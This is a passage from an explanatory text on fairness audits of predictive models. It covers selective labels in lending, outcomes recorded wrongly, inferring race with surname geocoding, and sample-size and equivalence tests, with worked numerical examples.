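A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them.

Suppose a bank wants to audit a model that flags applicants who are likely to default, so that the bank can refuse them. It has records of 1,000 city applicants and 1,000 rural ones, and in each group 800 would repay. Loan officers have made the decisions until now, granting 800 city loans and 450 rural loans. The table covers only the people who would repay, so every flag in it is a mistake.

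| People who would repay | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Granted a loan | 700, of whom the model flags 70 (10%) | 400, of whom the model flags 20 (5%) |
| Refused a loan | 100, of whom the model flags 30 (30%) | 400, of whom the model flags 180 (45%) |
| Everyone | 800, of whom the model flags 100 (12.5%) | 800, of whom the model flags 200 (25%) |

The bank can fill in only the first row, which covers the applicants it approved. Among them, the false positive rate is twice as high for city applicants as for rural ones, but among everyone who applied, it is twice as high for rural applicants. The officers approved rural applicants only when their files were excellent, and the model rarely flags an excellent file, so the bank's records include only the rural applicants least likely to be wrongly flagged.

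Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that zero disparity among accepted people does not guarantee zero disparity overall. If the bank audits its officers by calculating the share of good borrowers who got a loan, but only has records of people who got one, the result is 100% for every group and cannot reveal any disparity. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that comparing groups on selected records may be invalid unless the auditor states how the selection worked. The bank therefore has to find out what the officers looked at.

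The bank can first calculate bounds on each group's false positive rate. It can still score the refused applicants, and suppose the model flags 100 of the 200 city refusals and 300 of the 550 rural ones. Each group's rate is lowest if all the flagged applicants would have defaulted and all the others would have repaid, and highest if the reverse is true. The city rate then lies between 8.75% and 21.25%, and the rural rate between 3.1% and 45.7%. These bounds assume nothing about the refused applicants. Because the ranges overlap, the bank cannot tell which group is worse off, so it cannot report 10% against 5% as a finding.

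Lenders call filling in the missing outcomes "reject inference", and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists several versions of it. Valdrighi and colleagues calculate how errors in the guesses distort fairness measures. When the measure is the share of each group that would repay, the distortion in a group equals its refusal rate times the average error of the guesses for refused applicants. If the guesses understate repayment by 10 points in both groups, the city figure is 2 points too low, because officers refused 20% of city applicants, and the rural figure is 5.5 points too low, because they refused 55%. The bank would then see a 3.5-point gap even if both groups repaid equally often. The true gap is certain to be within a given tolerance if the gap after filling in and the difference between the distortions are each no more than half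 that tolerance. Estimating the difference between the distortions from accepted applicants also requires assuming that the officers' decisions depended only on what is in the file.

An auditor can instead give some records more weight. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use weights to correct for both selective labels and a different target population. If officers approved one in ten files of a certain kind, and that kind is twice as common at the branch where the bank will use the model, each approved loan of that kind counts 10 × 2 = 20 times. In tests on intensive-care records, this method tracked a model's true error in the target population better than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

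It rests on four assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded details, approval had nothing to do with whether they would repay.
- People with the same details repay equally often in both places.
- Every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.
- The records include every kind of person whom the new branch will see.

Ulichney and Coston note that the data cannot test the first two assumptions directly and can test the third only in part. The first fails if an officer relied on an impression from an interview. The third fails if the bank never lent to anyone without a credit history, because weighting cannot make up for having no cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using cases where the experts consistently agree. That may help a developer, but an auditor who suspects the officers of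 bias can hardly accept their agreement as the truth.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose the most lenient officer grants 80% of applications and a stricter one grants 60%. The auditor takes the lenient officer's loans, removes those the model rates riskiest until 60% of that officer's applications remain, and compares defaults with the stricter officer's. All the outcomes are on record, so the auditor doesn't have to guess any. The method assumes that applications reach officers at random and that the officers differ in leniency, and it gives no information about the 20% of applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. A bias audit would need to repeat it for each group, and an officer who is lenient with city applicants may not be lenient with rural ones.

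*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a set of methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improves on the usual rules of thumb, with a demonstration in criminal justice.

*Random approval.* The bank could lend to one in ten of the people it would otherwise refuse, chosen by lottery, which comes to 20 city applicants and 55 rural ones. If the sample were exactly in proportion, 40 of the 55 rural applicants would repay, and the model would have flagged 18 of those 40. Multiplying by ten and adding the loans already on record gives 200 wrong flags among 800 rural repayers, the true 25%. The bank has to stick to the lottery and offer the same terms as on other loans. It also has to accept about 15 rural and 10 city defaults, which hurt the borrowers as well as the bank, and samples this small can easily give an estimate that is far off.

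Auditors can sometimes find missing outcomes by examining cases that nobody investigated. For example, a welfare office that investigates only flagged claims can have inspectors check a random sample of the others, without telling them which claims were flagged. This assumes that the evidence still exists and that inspectors apply the same standard to flagged and unflagged claims. The method does not work for refused loans, because they have no repayment record.

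When possible, a random sample of the unseen cases is the best of these methods, because the auditor needs no assumptions about how earlier decisions were made. The bounds take little work to compute and belong in every report on selected records.

The hospital avoids this problem because it has an outcome for every appointment, but it may have a related one. If a clerk already phones some patients, a few who would have missed their appointments will have come because of the call. The table records them as attending, so a correct flag on one of them looks like a mistake. The hospital should mark which patients got a call and report their results separately.

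### Outcomes that somebody recorded wrongly

A complete outcome column can still contain errors that differ between groups. Crime is the standard example, because the data record arrests rather than crimes committed. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* finds that the offenders recorded in American stop-and-frisk data do not represent the real distribution of offending across racial groups, because officers choose whom to stop.

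Suppose two groups of 1,000 people live in different neighbourhoods, and 100 people in each reoffend. A model flags 140 people in each group, 50 who reoffend and 90 who do not, so its false discovery rate is 64% in both. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 80 of its 100 reoffenders. In the second they arrest 40. If arrests do not depend on the flags, 40 of the 50 flagged reoffenders in the first group will have an arrest on record, but only 20 of the 50 in the second. The false discovery rates measured from arrests are then 71% and 86%. An auditor would conclude that the model wrongly flags the lightly patrolled group more often, and a developer who tried to even out the rates would probably shift flags towards the neighbourhood with more police.

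An audit against arrest records can measure flag rates, which do not depend on outcomes, and how well the model predicts arrests in each group, but not how often the model is wrong about what people did. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would pass every test of error rates even if it reproduced all of the police's choices about whom to stop.

In the hospital example, the same problem arises if a receptionist logs late arrivals as no-shows. Suppose that 100 of group B's 400 recorded no-shows actually arrived late, and that the model had flagged 10 of those 100. The model then caught 170 of 300 real no-shows, or 57%, instead of 180 of 400. The ratio to group A's share rises from 0.75 to 0.94, and a model that failed the audit now passes. An auditor could find this error in an afternoon by comparing a sample of recorded no-shows from each group with the check-in log at the door. A second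 source will not always help, because an accurate record can still be a poor measure of what matters, as spending was a poor measure of illness in the health-cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

### What to write down about the data

Ding and colleagues published their census data with a datasheet, a structured description for the dataset's users. An audit needs a shorter one, which the hospital should complete before anyone calculates a rate.

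| What to record | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Booking system at all sites, extracted on 15 September 2026 |
| Dates | Vendor's training records end on 31 March 2026; audit rows run from 1 May to 31 August |
| Rows | One appointment per patient, picked at random, with a column for the site |
| Exclusions | Each reason, with the number of rows removed from each group |
| Target population | All outpatients next winter; each group's share of the audit rows and of current bookings |
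| Added positive cases | None; no-show rates are 10% in group A and 20% in group B |
| Score | Model version and threshold; uses only fields that staff had filled in two days before the appointment |
| Outcome | "Did not attend", which the receptionist enters on the day; number of blanks in each group |
| Earlier decisions | No decision hid an outcome; a column marks patients who got a reminder call |
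| Check on the outcome | 100 recorded no-shows from each group, compared with the check-in log |
| Group columns | Where each came from, and how many entries are blank |
| Untested assumptions | Patients will behave next winter as they did from May to August |

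## Finding out which group each person belongs to

The hospital's table needs a group for each of its 10,000 patients. If A and B are age bands, the auditor can work them out from the dates of birth in the booking system. If they are ethnic or religious groups, or patients with and without a disability, the column is often blank, and the auditor can then calculate only overall rates. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for about 6% of its US members. LinkedIn is allowed to ask its members for this information, but some organisations are not.

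### Where lenders may not ask

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The ban does not mention disability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, includes an exception in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* for a "self-test" of the lender's own compliance. The lender must then tell applicants that they need not answer and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on an answer or a refusal.

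For home loans, the lender must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex. If an applicant declines to answer, a separate CFPB provision requires the lender to record these details from appearance or surname as far as possible. Mortgage data therefore mix applicants' own answers with loan officers' guesses.

The ban survived this year's changes to the regulation, but the reasons to measure gaps between groups have weakened. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has no longer recognised "disparate impact", which is discrimination through a practice's unequal effects, even if unintended (Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). A companion rule narrows the collection of data on small-business borrowers, according to KPMG (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims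 (Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the Regulation B changes on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A lender planning a bias audit should ask its lawyers whether the self-test exception still applies, because the exception covers tests of compliance with the Act, and the CFPB now holds that the Act does not cover unequal effects.

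According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), US health plans can ask new members about their race but cannot get this information for existing members. In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act governs the use of sensitive data to detect bias.

### Asking people

A person's own answer is the best evidence of which group they belong to, and a question on a form is easy to add. But the people who answer usually differ from those who don't. Suppose the hospital emails the question to all 10,000 patients. Among the no-shows, 320 of the 800 in group A reply, and 80 of the 400 in group B. The group B patients who reply are mostly long-standing ones, whose fuller records make them easier to predict. The model had flagged 48 of these 80, or 60%, and it had also flagged 60% of the group A patients who replied. The auditor therefore finds no gap, although the model flagged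 only 45% of all group B no-shows.

The hospital should ask patients which group they belong to at booking rather than at check-in. Patients who miss their appointments never check in, and the audit's main measure is calculated entirely from those patients.

Osoba and colleagues, who built LinkedIn's system, report that members who volunteered their race differ systematically from those who did not. The company tried to correct for this with propensity scores, which estimate how likely each person is to respond. The corrected results pointed in the right direction, but LinkedIn dropped the idea because the size of the results was hard to get right and every system under test would have needed its own correction.

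### Using a register or a panel

An auditor can also match people to a list that already records the group. Voter files in several southern US states include self-reported race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, linked North Carolina's file to car insurance premiums, but used ZIP code averages rather than what each voter paid. Voter files leave out anyone who has not registered, including non-citizens. Matching also misses people who have moved or changed their name, and sometimes links records from two different people. If the hospital's B patients are more often recent immigrants, the match will drop many of them and keep the most settled ones.

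Researchers often buy such files from commercial suppliers, and people lose some privacy when someone matches the two lists. For disability, the only list may be a benefits register or medical records, which will miss disabled people who have never claimed a benefit or seen a specialist.

A separate panel avoids the matching. The hospital could pay 300 patients from each group to state their group and let the auditor use their appointment records. Recruiting equal numbers ensures that the smaller group is well represented, which a general survey cannot do. But the hospital has to pay every participant, and volunteers probably miss fewer appointments than the average patient. If group B's volunteers miss 10% of their appointments instead of 20%, the auditor has 30 no-shows from that group to analyse rather than 60. A lender would find recruiting even harder, because the applicants it refused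 have little reason to help.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Without any of these, American auditors mostly fall back on proxy inference, and the usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and the CFPB used it in a 2013 case that cost the car lender Ally Bank $98 million. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each group:

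> P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

The first term comes from a census table of surnames. The second is the share of the group's national population that lives in the person's area. Auditors can more easily use the group's share of the area's population divided by its share of the country's, since the two differ only by a factor that is the same for every group and cancels out.

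Suppose that 40% of people nationally with a patient's surname are white, 15% are Black and 38% are Asian, and that the patient lives in an area that is 60% Black. These figures are invented, but the national shares are close to those in the 2020 census.

| Group | Share of surname | Share of area | Share of country | Surname × area ÷ country | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 20% | 58% | 0.138 | 10.9% |
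| Black | 15% | 60% | 12% | 0.750 | 59.5% |
| Hispanic | 3% | 10% | 19% | 0.016 | 1.3% |
| Asian | 38% | 5% | 6% | 0.317 | 25.1% |
| Other | 4% | 5% | 5% | 0.040 | 3.2% |

The fifth column adds up to 1.26, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. Based on the surname alone, the patient is most likely white, but once the address is added, they are most likely Black, with a one in four chance of being Asian. Dividing by the national share keeps the size of each group from counting twice, because the surname shares and the area shares both reflect it.

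The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group. But Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* that Asian Americans called Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown.

### How accurate the guesses are

BISG misclassifies 15.1% of Florida voters when an auditor assigns each person to their most likely group. It also misses 99% of the people in the "Other" category, according to Argyle and Barber's figures, which *STRATA* (2025) cites. An audit that uses these assignments therefore leaves almost all of those people out of its result for "Other".

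Rare surnames are another source of error. The census surname list released in April 2026 contains 156,620 surnames, each held by at least 100 people, and covers about 90% of the population. For everyone else, the method has no surname data, so its estimate is just the racial mix of the area. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida have unlisted surnames, as do 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters and 6% to 11% of white voters. They then trained a model on full names from four other states' voter files. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, when estimating a neighbourhood's racial make-up in North Carolina.

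| Group | BISG, all voters | BISG, unlisted surnames | Full-name model, unlisted surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.2 | 13.7 | 7.6 |
| Black | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Hispanic | 4.5 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Asian | 1.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

The low error for Asian voters is misleading, because 1.2 points is more than half of their roughly 2% share of the state's voters.

The pattern of the errors matters more to an audit than their number. Among voters with unlisted surnames, Dasanaike and Imai found that BISG did worst for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest neighbourhoods and for white voters in the poorest. Income affects who gets a loan, and probably who misses a hospital appointment, so these errors are related to the outcomes the auditor compares. The full-name model reduced most of this pattern.

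It is unclear whether first names improve estimates of race. They helped considerably for voters with unlisted surnames in Dasanaike and Imai's study, but LinkedIn found no meaningful improvement when it tested them on its members. LinkedIn could only check its estimates against the 6% of members who had stated their race, so its test is weaker.

### What the errors do to the measured gap

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. One is to assign each person to the likeliest group and then treat the assignment as fact. The other is to let each person count partly in every group, so that the patient above counts as 0.595 of a Black patient and 0.251 of an Asian one. For the hospital, the weighted version of the main measure would be:

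> group B's share caught = sum of P(B) over flagged no-shows ÷ sum of P(B) over all no-shows

Chen and colleagues compare the two methods with an invented lender. A rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group X and 30 from group Y, and a poor one has 30 from X and 70 from Y. The auditor knows only which neighbourhood each applicant lives in. In the first case, the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. In the second, it approves 70% of X and 80% of Y in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of X and 30% of Y in the poor one. The third row below swaps the two groups' rates, so that Y does worse than X within each neighbourhood. Each gap is X's approval rate minus Y's, in percentage points.

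| Lending policy | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Y does better than X next door | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Y does worse than X next door | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

In the second row, the lender approves 73 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 27 of the 100 in the poor one. Assigning everyone to their most likely group counts the rich neighbourhood as all X and the poor one as all Y, so the gap in approval rates is 73 − 27 = 46 percentage points. Weighting by the group probabilities gives X an approval rate of 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59.2% and Y a rate of 40.8%, a gap of 18.4 points.

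Assignment overstates the gap in all three rows because it counts Y's richest applicants as X and X's poorest as Y. Weighting is exact when people with the same surname and address are treated the same regardless of group. It overstates the gap when Y applicants do better than X applicants with the same surname and address, and understates it when they do worse. If the hospital is right to think that the model serves B patients worse than A patients with similar names and addresses, a weighted gap above the tolerance means the true gap is larger still. A weighted gap within the tolerance would be much weaker evidence that the true gap is also within it.

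Chen and colleagues then checked both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded race. They inferred race from neighbourhood alone because the public data omit surnames. Assignment overstated the gaps in approval rates because it understated the rates for Black and Hispanic applicants but got the rate for white applicants about right. Weighting understated the gaps. Raising the certainty cut-off for assigning a group from 50% to 90% made the overstatement larger and left 63% of applicants with no group, up from 6.5%. Chen and colleagues don't recommend a low cut-off either, because its smaller error comes from two opposite errors that happen to cancel.

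Assignment can also shrink a gap. Within a single area, only surnames distinguish people, and Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that assignment then shrinks the gap by a proportion equal to the sum of two error rates. If 10% of the people assigned to X really belong to Y, and 20% of those assigned to Y really belong to X, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 14. The proof assumes that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Assignment also distorts estimates of group size. Assigning Florida voters to their most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2, while averaging the probabilities understated the two shares by only 1.4 and 0.8.

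The same problem affects regressions, which compare groups while holding other factors such as driving history constant. Xin and colleagues show that when a regression uses inferred race as a category, each group's estimated effect mixes the true effects of several groups. This usually pulls the estimates towards the majority group, even when most people are assigned to the right group. In their insurance data, the errors also varied with a ZIP code's racial mix and income, so a gap could come out larger or smaller than the one measured with self-reported race. This matters to insurance regulators, who contemplate the use of inferred race in both Colorado's draft testing framework and a New York circular letter.

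### Bounds, and a small sample of true answers

Without true group data, an auditor can still work out the range of gaps that would fit the records. Kallus and colleagues showed how in 2022, and Elzayn and colleagues used a related approach in 2025 for racial gaps in US tax audits, according to Xin and colleagues. For the second lending policy, the auditor knows that 73 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood got loans and that 30 of the 100 belong to Y. Between 43 and 70 of the successful applicants there are therefore from X. In the poor neighbourhood, between 0 and 27 successful applicants are from X. X's overall approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%, and the gap could be anywhere from 14 points in Y's favour to 94 points in X's favour.

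An audit cannot reach a conclusion from such a range, but the range shows how little can be learned from neighbourhood alone. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group, with the same numbers of approvals, the range would be 36 to 56 points. Adding surnames also narrows the range, because it moves more of the probabilities of group membership close to 0 or 1.

Making an assumption can reduce the range to a single estimate. The BIRDiE method, which McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that surnames have no effect on the outcome among people of the same race and area. This assumption could fail if, for example, a lender treats Vietnamese and Japanese surnames differently, since both count as Asian.

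Learning the actual race of a few people often helps more than improving the formula. The weighted estimate in the second row is wrong only because Y applicants do 10 points better than their X neighbours. If the lender learned the race of a random sample of applicants in each neighbourhood, it could measure that difference and correct the error. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the error is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 4.2 points for each group, or 8.4 points in all. Subtracting this from the estimated gap of 18.4 points gives the true gap of 10. The sample has to be random, because relying on volunteers would bring back the bias of the hospital's email survey. The number of people needed depends on the size of the gap.

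The hospital is allowed to ask patients which group they belong to, so it should ask first and infer the group only for patients who leave the question blank. It should report results for the two sets of patients separately, because a gap between groups that appears in only one set may come from how the hospital determined group membership.

### How LinkedIn estimates race

LinkedIn's system computes BISG probabilities for US members when a test needs them, combines them with the survey answers, and keeps only group totals. The team that holds the probabilities never sees the test results for individual members, and the product team never sees the probabilities. Both teams work on encrypted data, and the company deletes members' records afterwards. Badrinarayanan and colleagues add that members can opt out and that the estimates do not affect how the company's AI treats any member.

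Osoba and colleagues report results for two systems. The first ranks members, and the test compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else. It found no sign that the system ranked either group unfairly in the top six places. The second system recommends items to members. The confidence intervals for all six racial groups overlapped, which the company counts as low bias.

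That second result is weaker than it looks. Members whose names and addresses fit several groups count partly in all of them, which makes the groups' results more similar, and the intervals leave out the error in the race estimates. Every group's score was below 80% of the average for all users, which is possible only if the members in the test differ from other users. LinkedIn thinks the most likely explanation is that it had to exclude non-US members and residents of certain states with privacy laws.

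LinkedIn defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, rather than by only the people without the outcome. With the hospital's figures, this definition would change the ratio from 1.375 to 1.22, which is within the 80% rule's band.

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which looks for gaps in how often hosts accept guests, has an outside research partner estimate the race that a guest appears to be. This estimate may be better than the guest's own answer, since a host who discriminates is reacting to appearances. Meta uses BISG to measure how it delivers advertisements, and outside organisations help collect encrypted survey responses.

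### The objection to inferring race

The main objection to inference is that it imposes a race on people who never stated one, and may get it wrong. Because of this concern, LinkedIn rejected an early design that would have inferred members' backgrounds from the affiliations they express on the site. LinkedIn responds to the objection by saying that it gives each person temporary probabilities, which it doesn't store, rather than a single race.

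This reply is only partly convincing. In Badrinarayanan and colleagues' table of invented people, someone called Diaz in one California ZIP code is 81% likely to be Hispanic, and most people would read that as a label. LinkedIn lowers any probability above 82.5%, but mainly to hide which members answered the survey. Deleting the estimates and keeping them away from decisions protects members more than expressing them as percentages does. The opt-out gives members some control, but it also removes those who use it from the measurement, and the members who distrust the company most are probably the most likely to opt out.

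LinkedIn also defends estimating race by arguing that without any estimate, unequal treatment by race would go unnoticed. This is a good argument only if the company has asked people their race and could not get enough answers.

The categories are also open to criticism. LinkedIn's version of BISG has six groups, none of them for people of Middle Eastern descent. The US government added such a category in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Osoba and colleagues doubt that the method would work at all in Europe, because countries there do not agree on which groups matter. Migration status is the main concern in some places, and religion or Roma descent in others.

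Chasalow and colleagues' method may make it possible to infer people's groups from their names in more countries. It replaces the census surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. They tested it by inferring the religious sects of Lebanese voters. An auditor in Lebanon could use it to check a model for sectarian bias without asking anyone's religion, but anyone else with a list of names could also use it to guess people's sects.

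## How many records the audit needs

The hospital's 10,000 appointments are a sample, and a different 10,000 would have given slightly different miss rates. The auditor needs to know how far the measured gap of 15 points could be from the true gap, meaning the gap across all the appointments the hospital could have drawn. The usual yardstick is the standard error of the gap:

> √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 800 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 400) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points

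Here 40% and 55% are the miss rates, and 800 and 400 are the numbers of no-shows, in groups A and B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about 9 to 21 percentage points. If many auditors each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the effective sample size for a miss rate is the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group. Here that number is 400. The 8,800 patients who kept their appointments do not make the rate more precise.

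Zero is well outside the interval, so the model almost certainly misses more of group B's no-shows than group A's. But the interval includes 10 points, the tolerance set in the hospital's plan. The ratio of the shares caught is 0.75, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.85, which includes the plan's limit of 0.8. So the hospital has strong evidence of a gap but much weaker evidence that the gap is bigger than it agreed to accept.

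Estimates for small subgroups are far less precise. Suppose the auditor finds that the model missed 11 of the 20 no-shows among group B women over 80. That is a miss rate of 55%, give or take 22 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to about three quarters.

These intervals account only for sampling error, not for errors in the outcome column or in inferred group membership. They also assume that each record is a separate person. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of hospital readmissions by race used 43 and 31 readmissions from only 38 and 24 patients. The hospital avoids this problem by using one appointment per patient.

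### The formula

The hospital could have worked out beforehand that 10,000 records were too few. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for comparing two groups. The auditor starts by assuming that the gap is no larger than the tolerance, and gives up that assumption only if the records contradict it strongly enough. The number of records needed is:

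> n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ_A² ÷ p + σ_B² ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ (τ − T)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Total records, both groups together | To be calculated |
| z₁ | Standard errors by which the measured gap must exceed the tolerance before the auditor declares a violation | 1.96, for a 5% significance level |
| z₂ | Extra margin that gives the audit its power, the chance of detecting a real violation | 0.84, for 80% power |
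| σ_A², σ_B² | Variance of each group's rate, per record | Depends on the rate |
| p | Share of the records that come from group A | The auditor's choice |
| τ | The true gap that the audit should be able to detect | 5 points, or 0.05 |
| T | The tolerance | 0 |

The variance is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the share of the group's records that the rate uses. A flag rate uses every record, so the share is 1. A miss rate uses only the no-shows, so the share is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. (In Singh and colleagues' own table, the row for the share of flags that are right has the true positive rate where that share should be.)

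The total is smallest when the auditor takes more records from the group with the larger σ, in the proportion p = σ_A ÷ (σ_A + σ_B). The formula then becomes:

> n = [(z₁ + z₂) × (σ_A + σ_B) ÷ (τ − T)]²

The table works it out for two 5-point gaps.

| | Flag rates of 15% and 20% | Miss rates of 40% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| σ_A² | 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 | 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 2.4 |
| σ_B² | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.20 = 1.2375 |
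| σ_A + σ_B | 0.757 | 2.662 |
| Records needed | (2.80 × 0.757 ÷ 0.05)² = about 1,800 | (2.80 × 2.662 ÷ 0.05)² = about 22,200 |
| Best split, A to B | 47 to 53 | 58 to 42 |

The gap is the same size, but comparing miss rates takes twelve times as many records. Most of the difference arises because no-shows are rare, with only about 3,150 in the 22,200 records. The rest arises because a rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 15%. If the hospital already knows who failed to turn up, it can save work by scoring only no-shows, about 1,530 from each group, but it then can't measure wrong flags.

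The split between the groups also matters. If the hospital kept its usual mix of 80% group A and 20% group B, it would need about 28,800 records to compare miss rates. The size of the gap matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of records needed.

Singh and colleagues tried the formula on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, comparing white and Black Americans. The flag rates differed by 9 points, and detecting that difference takes 855 records. The true positive rates, 79% and 68%, differed by 11 points, but detecting that takes 1,379 records, about 1.6 times as many. The increase is smaller than in the hospital example because high earners are much more common in these data than no-shows are in the hospital's. Both figures assume the best split of records between the two groups. Black people made up only 7% of the records, and by the same formula,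 an auditor who drew records at random would need about four times the 855.

The auditor has to guess the rates before collecting the data. Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot, and combining the pilot's results with the main study's at the end to avoid bias. The formula uses a z₁ of 1.96, which makes the chance of a false alarm 2.5% rather than the stated 5%, because the test is for a gap in one direction only. A 5% significance level needs a z₁ of 1.645, which would reduce the 22,200 records to about 17,500.

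The hospital's actual question was whether a gap of 15 points exceeds a tolerance of 10. The distance τ − T is again 5 points, so the audit again needs about 22,200 records. With 10,000 records in its usual mix, the hospital had only about a 38% chance of proving a violation if the true gap was exactly 15.

### Failing to find a gap and showing there is none

Suppose the hospital had audited only 1,000 appointments, with 80 no-shows in group A and 40 in group B, and found the same miss rates as before. The best estimate of the gap would still be 15 points, but the interval would run from −4 to 34 points. Because the interval contains zero, a conventional test would find no significant difference, and the vendor could truthfully report that.

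The confusion also appears in the research literature. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval contains zero. Under that rule the 1,000-record audit earns a certificate and the 10,000-record audit does not, so a vendor would have the best chance of a certificate by testing as few people as possible.

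Three of the same researchers are more careful in a later paper, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026). They compare the lowest gap that the records can support with a preset tolerance. If that gap is above the tolerance, the auditor can declare a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is a gap, but it may be acceptable. If it is zero, the auditor has not shown a gap in that direction. No result of this test proves that a model is fair.

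To prove that, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses. Singh and colleagues recommend their original version for outside auditors, who want to be able to conclude that a model is unfair, and suggest that internal auditors might prefer to switch it. The auditor then assumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the model has to overturn that assumption. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, develop the idea using equivalence testing, a method that drug regulators use to establish that two products work alike. Their rule compares a 90% interval, which amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%, with the tolerance:

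- *Pass:* the whole interval is within the tolerance.
- *Fail:* the whole interval is outside it.
- *Insufficient information:* the interval crosses the limit. This does not count as a pass.

The hospital's 90% interval runs from 10.01 to 19.99 points, so the model fails by a hundredth of a point. With a 95% interval, the verdict would be "insufficient information". The plan should therefore have stated the confidence level alongside the tolerance.

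Verdicts this close can also change with the numerical settings used to calculate a model's predictions. *Same Model, Different People* recalculated models' predictions under different settings, and 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point tolerance switched between pass and fail. None of the other 43 did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results.

The reversed test needs the most records when a model is only just acceptable. The figures below use the same formula and z values, with group A's miss rate at 40% and a tolerance of 10 points.

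| True gap | Records needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 points | about 5,500 |
| 5 points | about 22,200 |
| 9 points | about 558,000 |

With 10,000 records, the hospital would have cleared a model with no gap about nine times in ten. A clinic with 1,000 appointments could never pass at these miss rates, because its 90% interval would extend about 16 points on either side of the estimate. The main objection to reversing the test is that a small organisation cannot pass even if its model is perfectly even-handed. But a clinic that cannot tell a gap of 0 points from a gap of 15 has no basis for claiming that its model is fair, so "insufficient information" is an accurate result.

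Auditors of prices commonly fit a regression of price on race and risk, but the textbook formula for its standard errors doesn't suit pricing algorithms. The formula assumes that prices include random error, whereas an algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer. Huang and Hooker recalculated the standard errors for quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers and found the textbook ones too large or too small by a factor of up to 2.6. A test for variables that stand in for race flagged none of the insurers with the textbook formula and 16 with the corrected one.

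### Many groups at once

An auditor who tests 20 separate groups at a 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if no group is treated unfairly (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test much less likely to detect a real gap.

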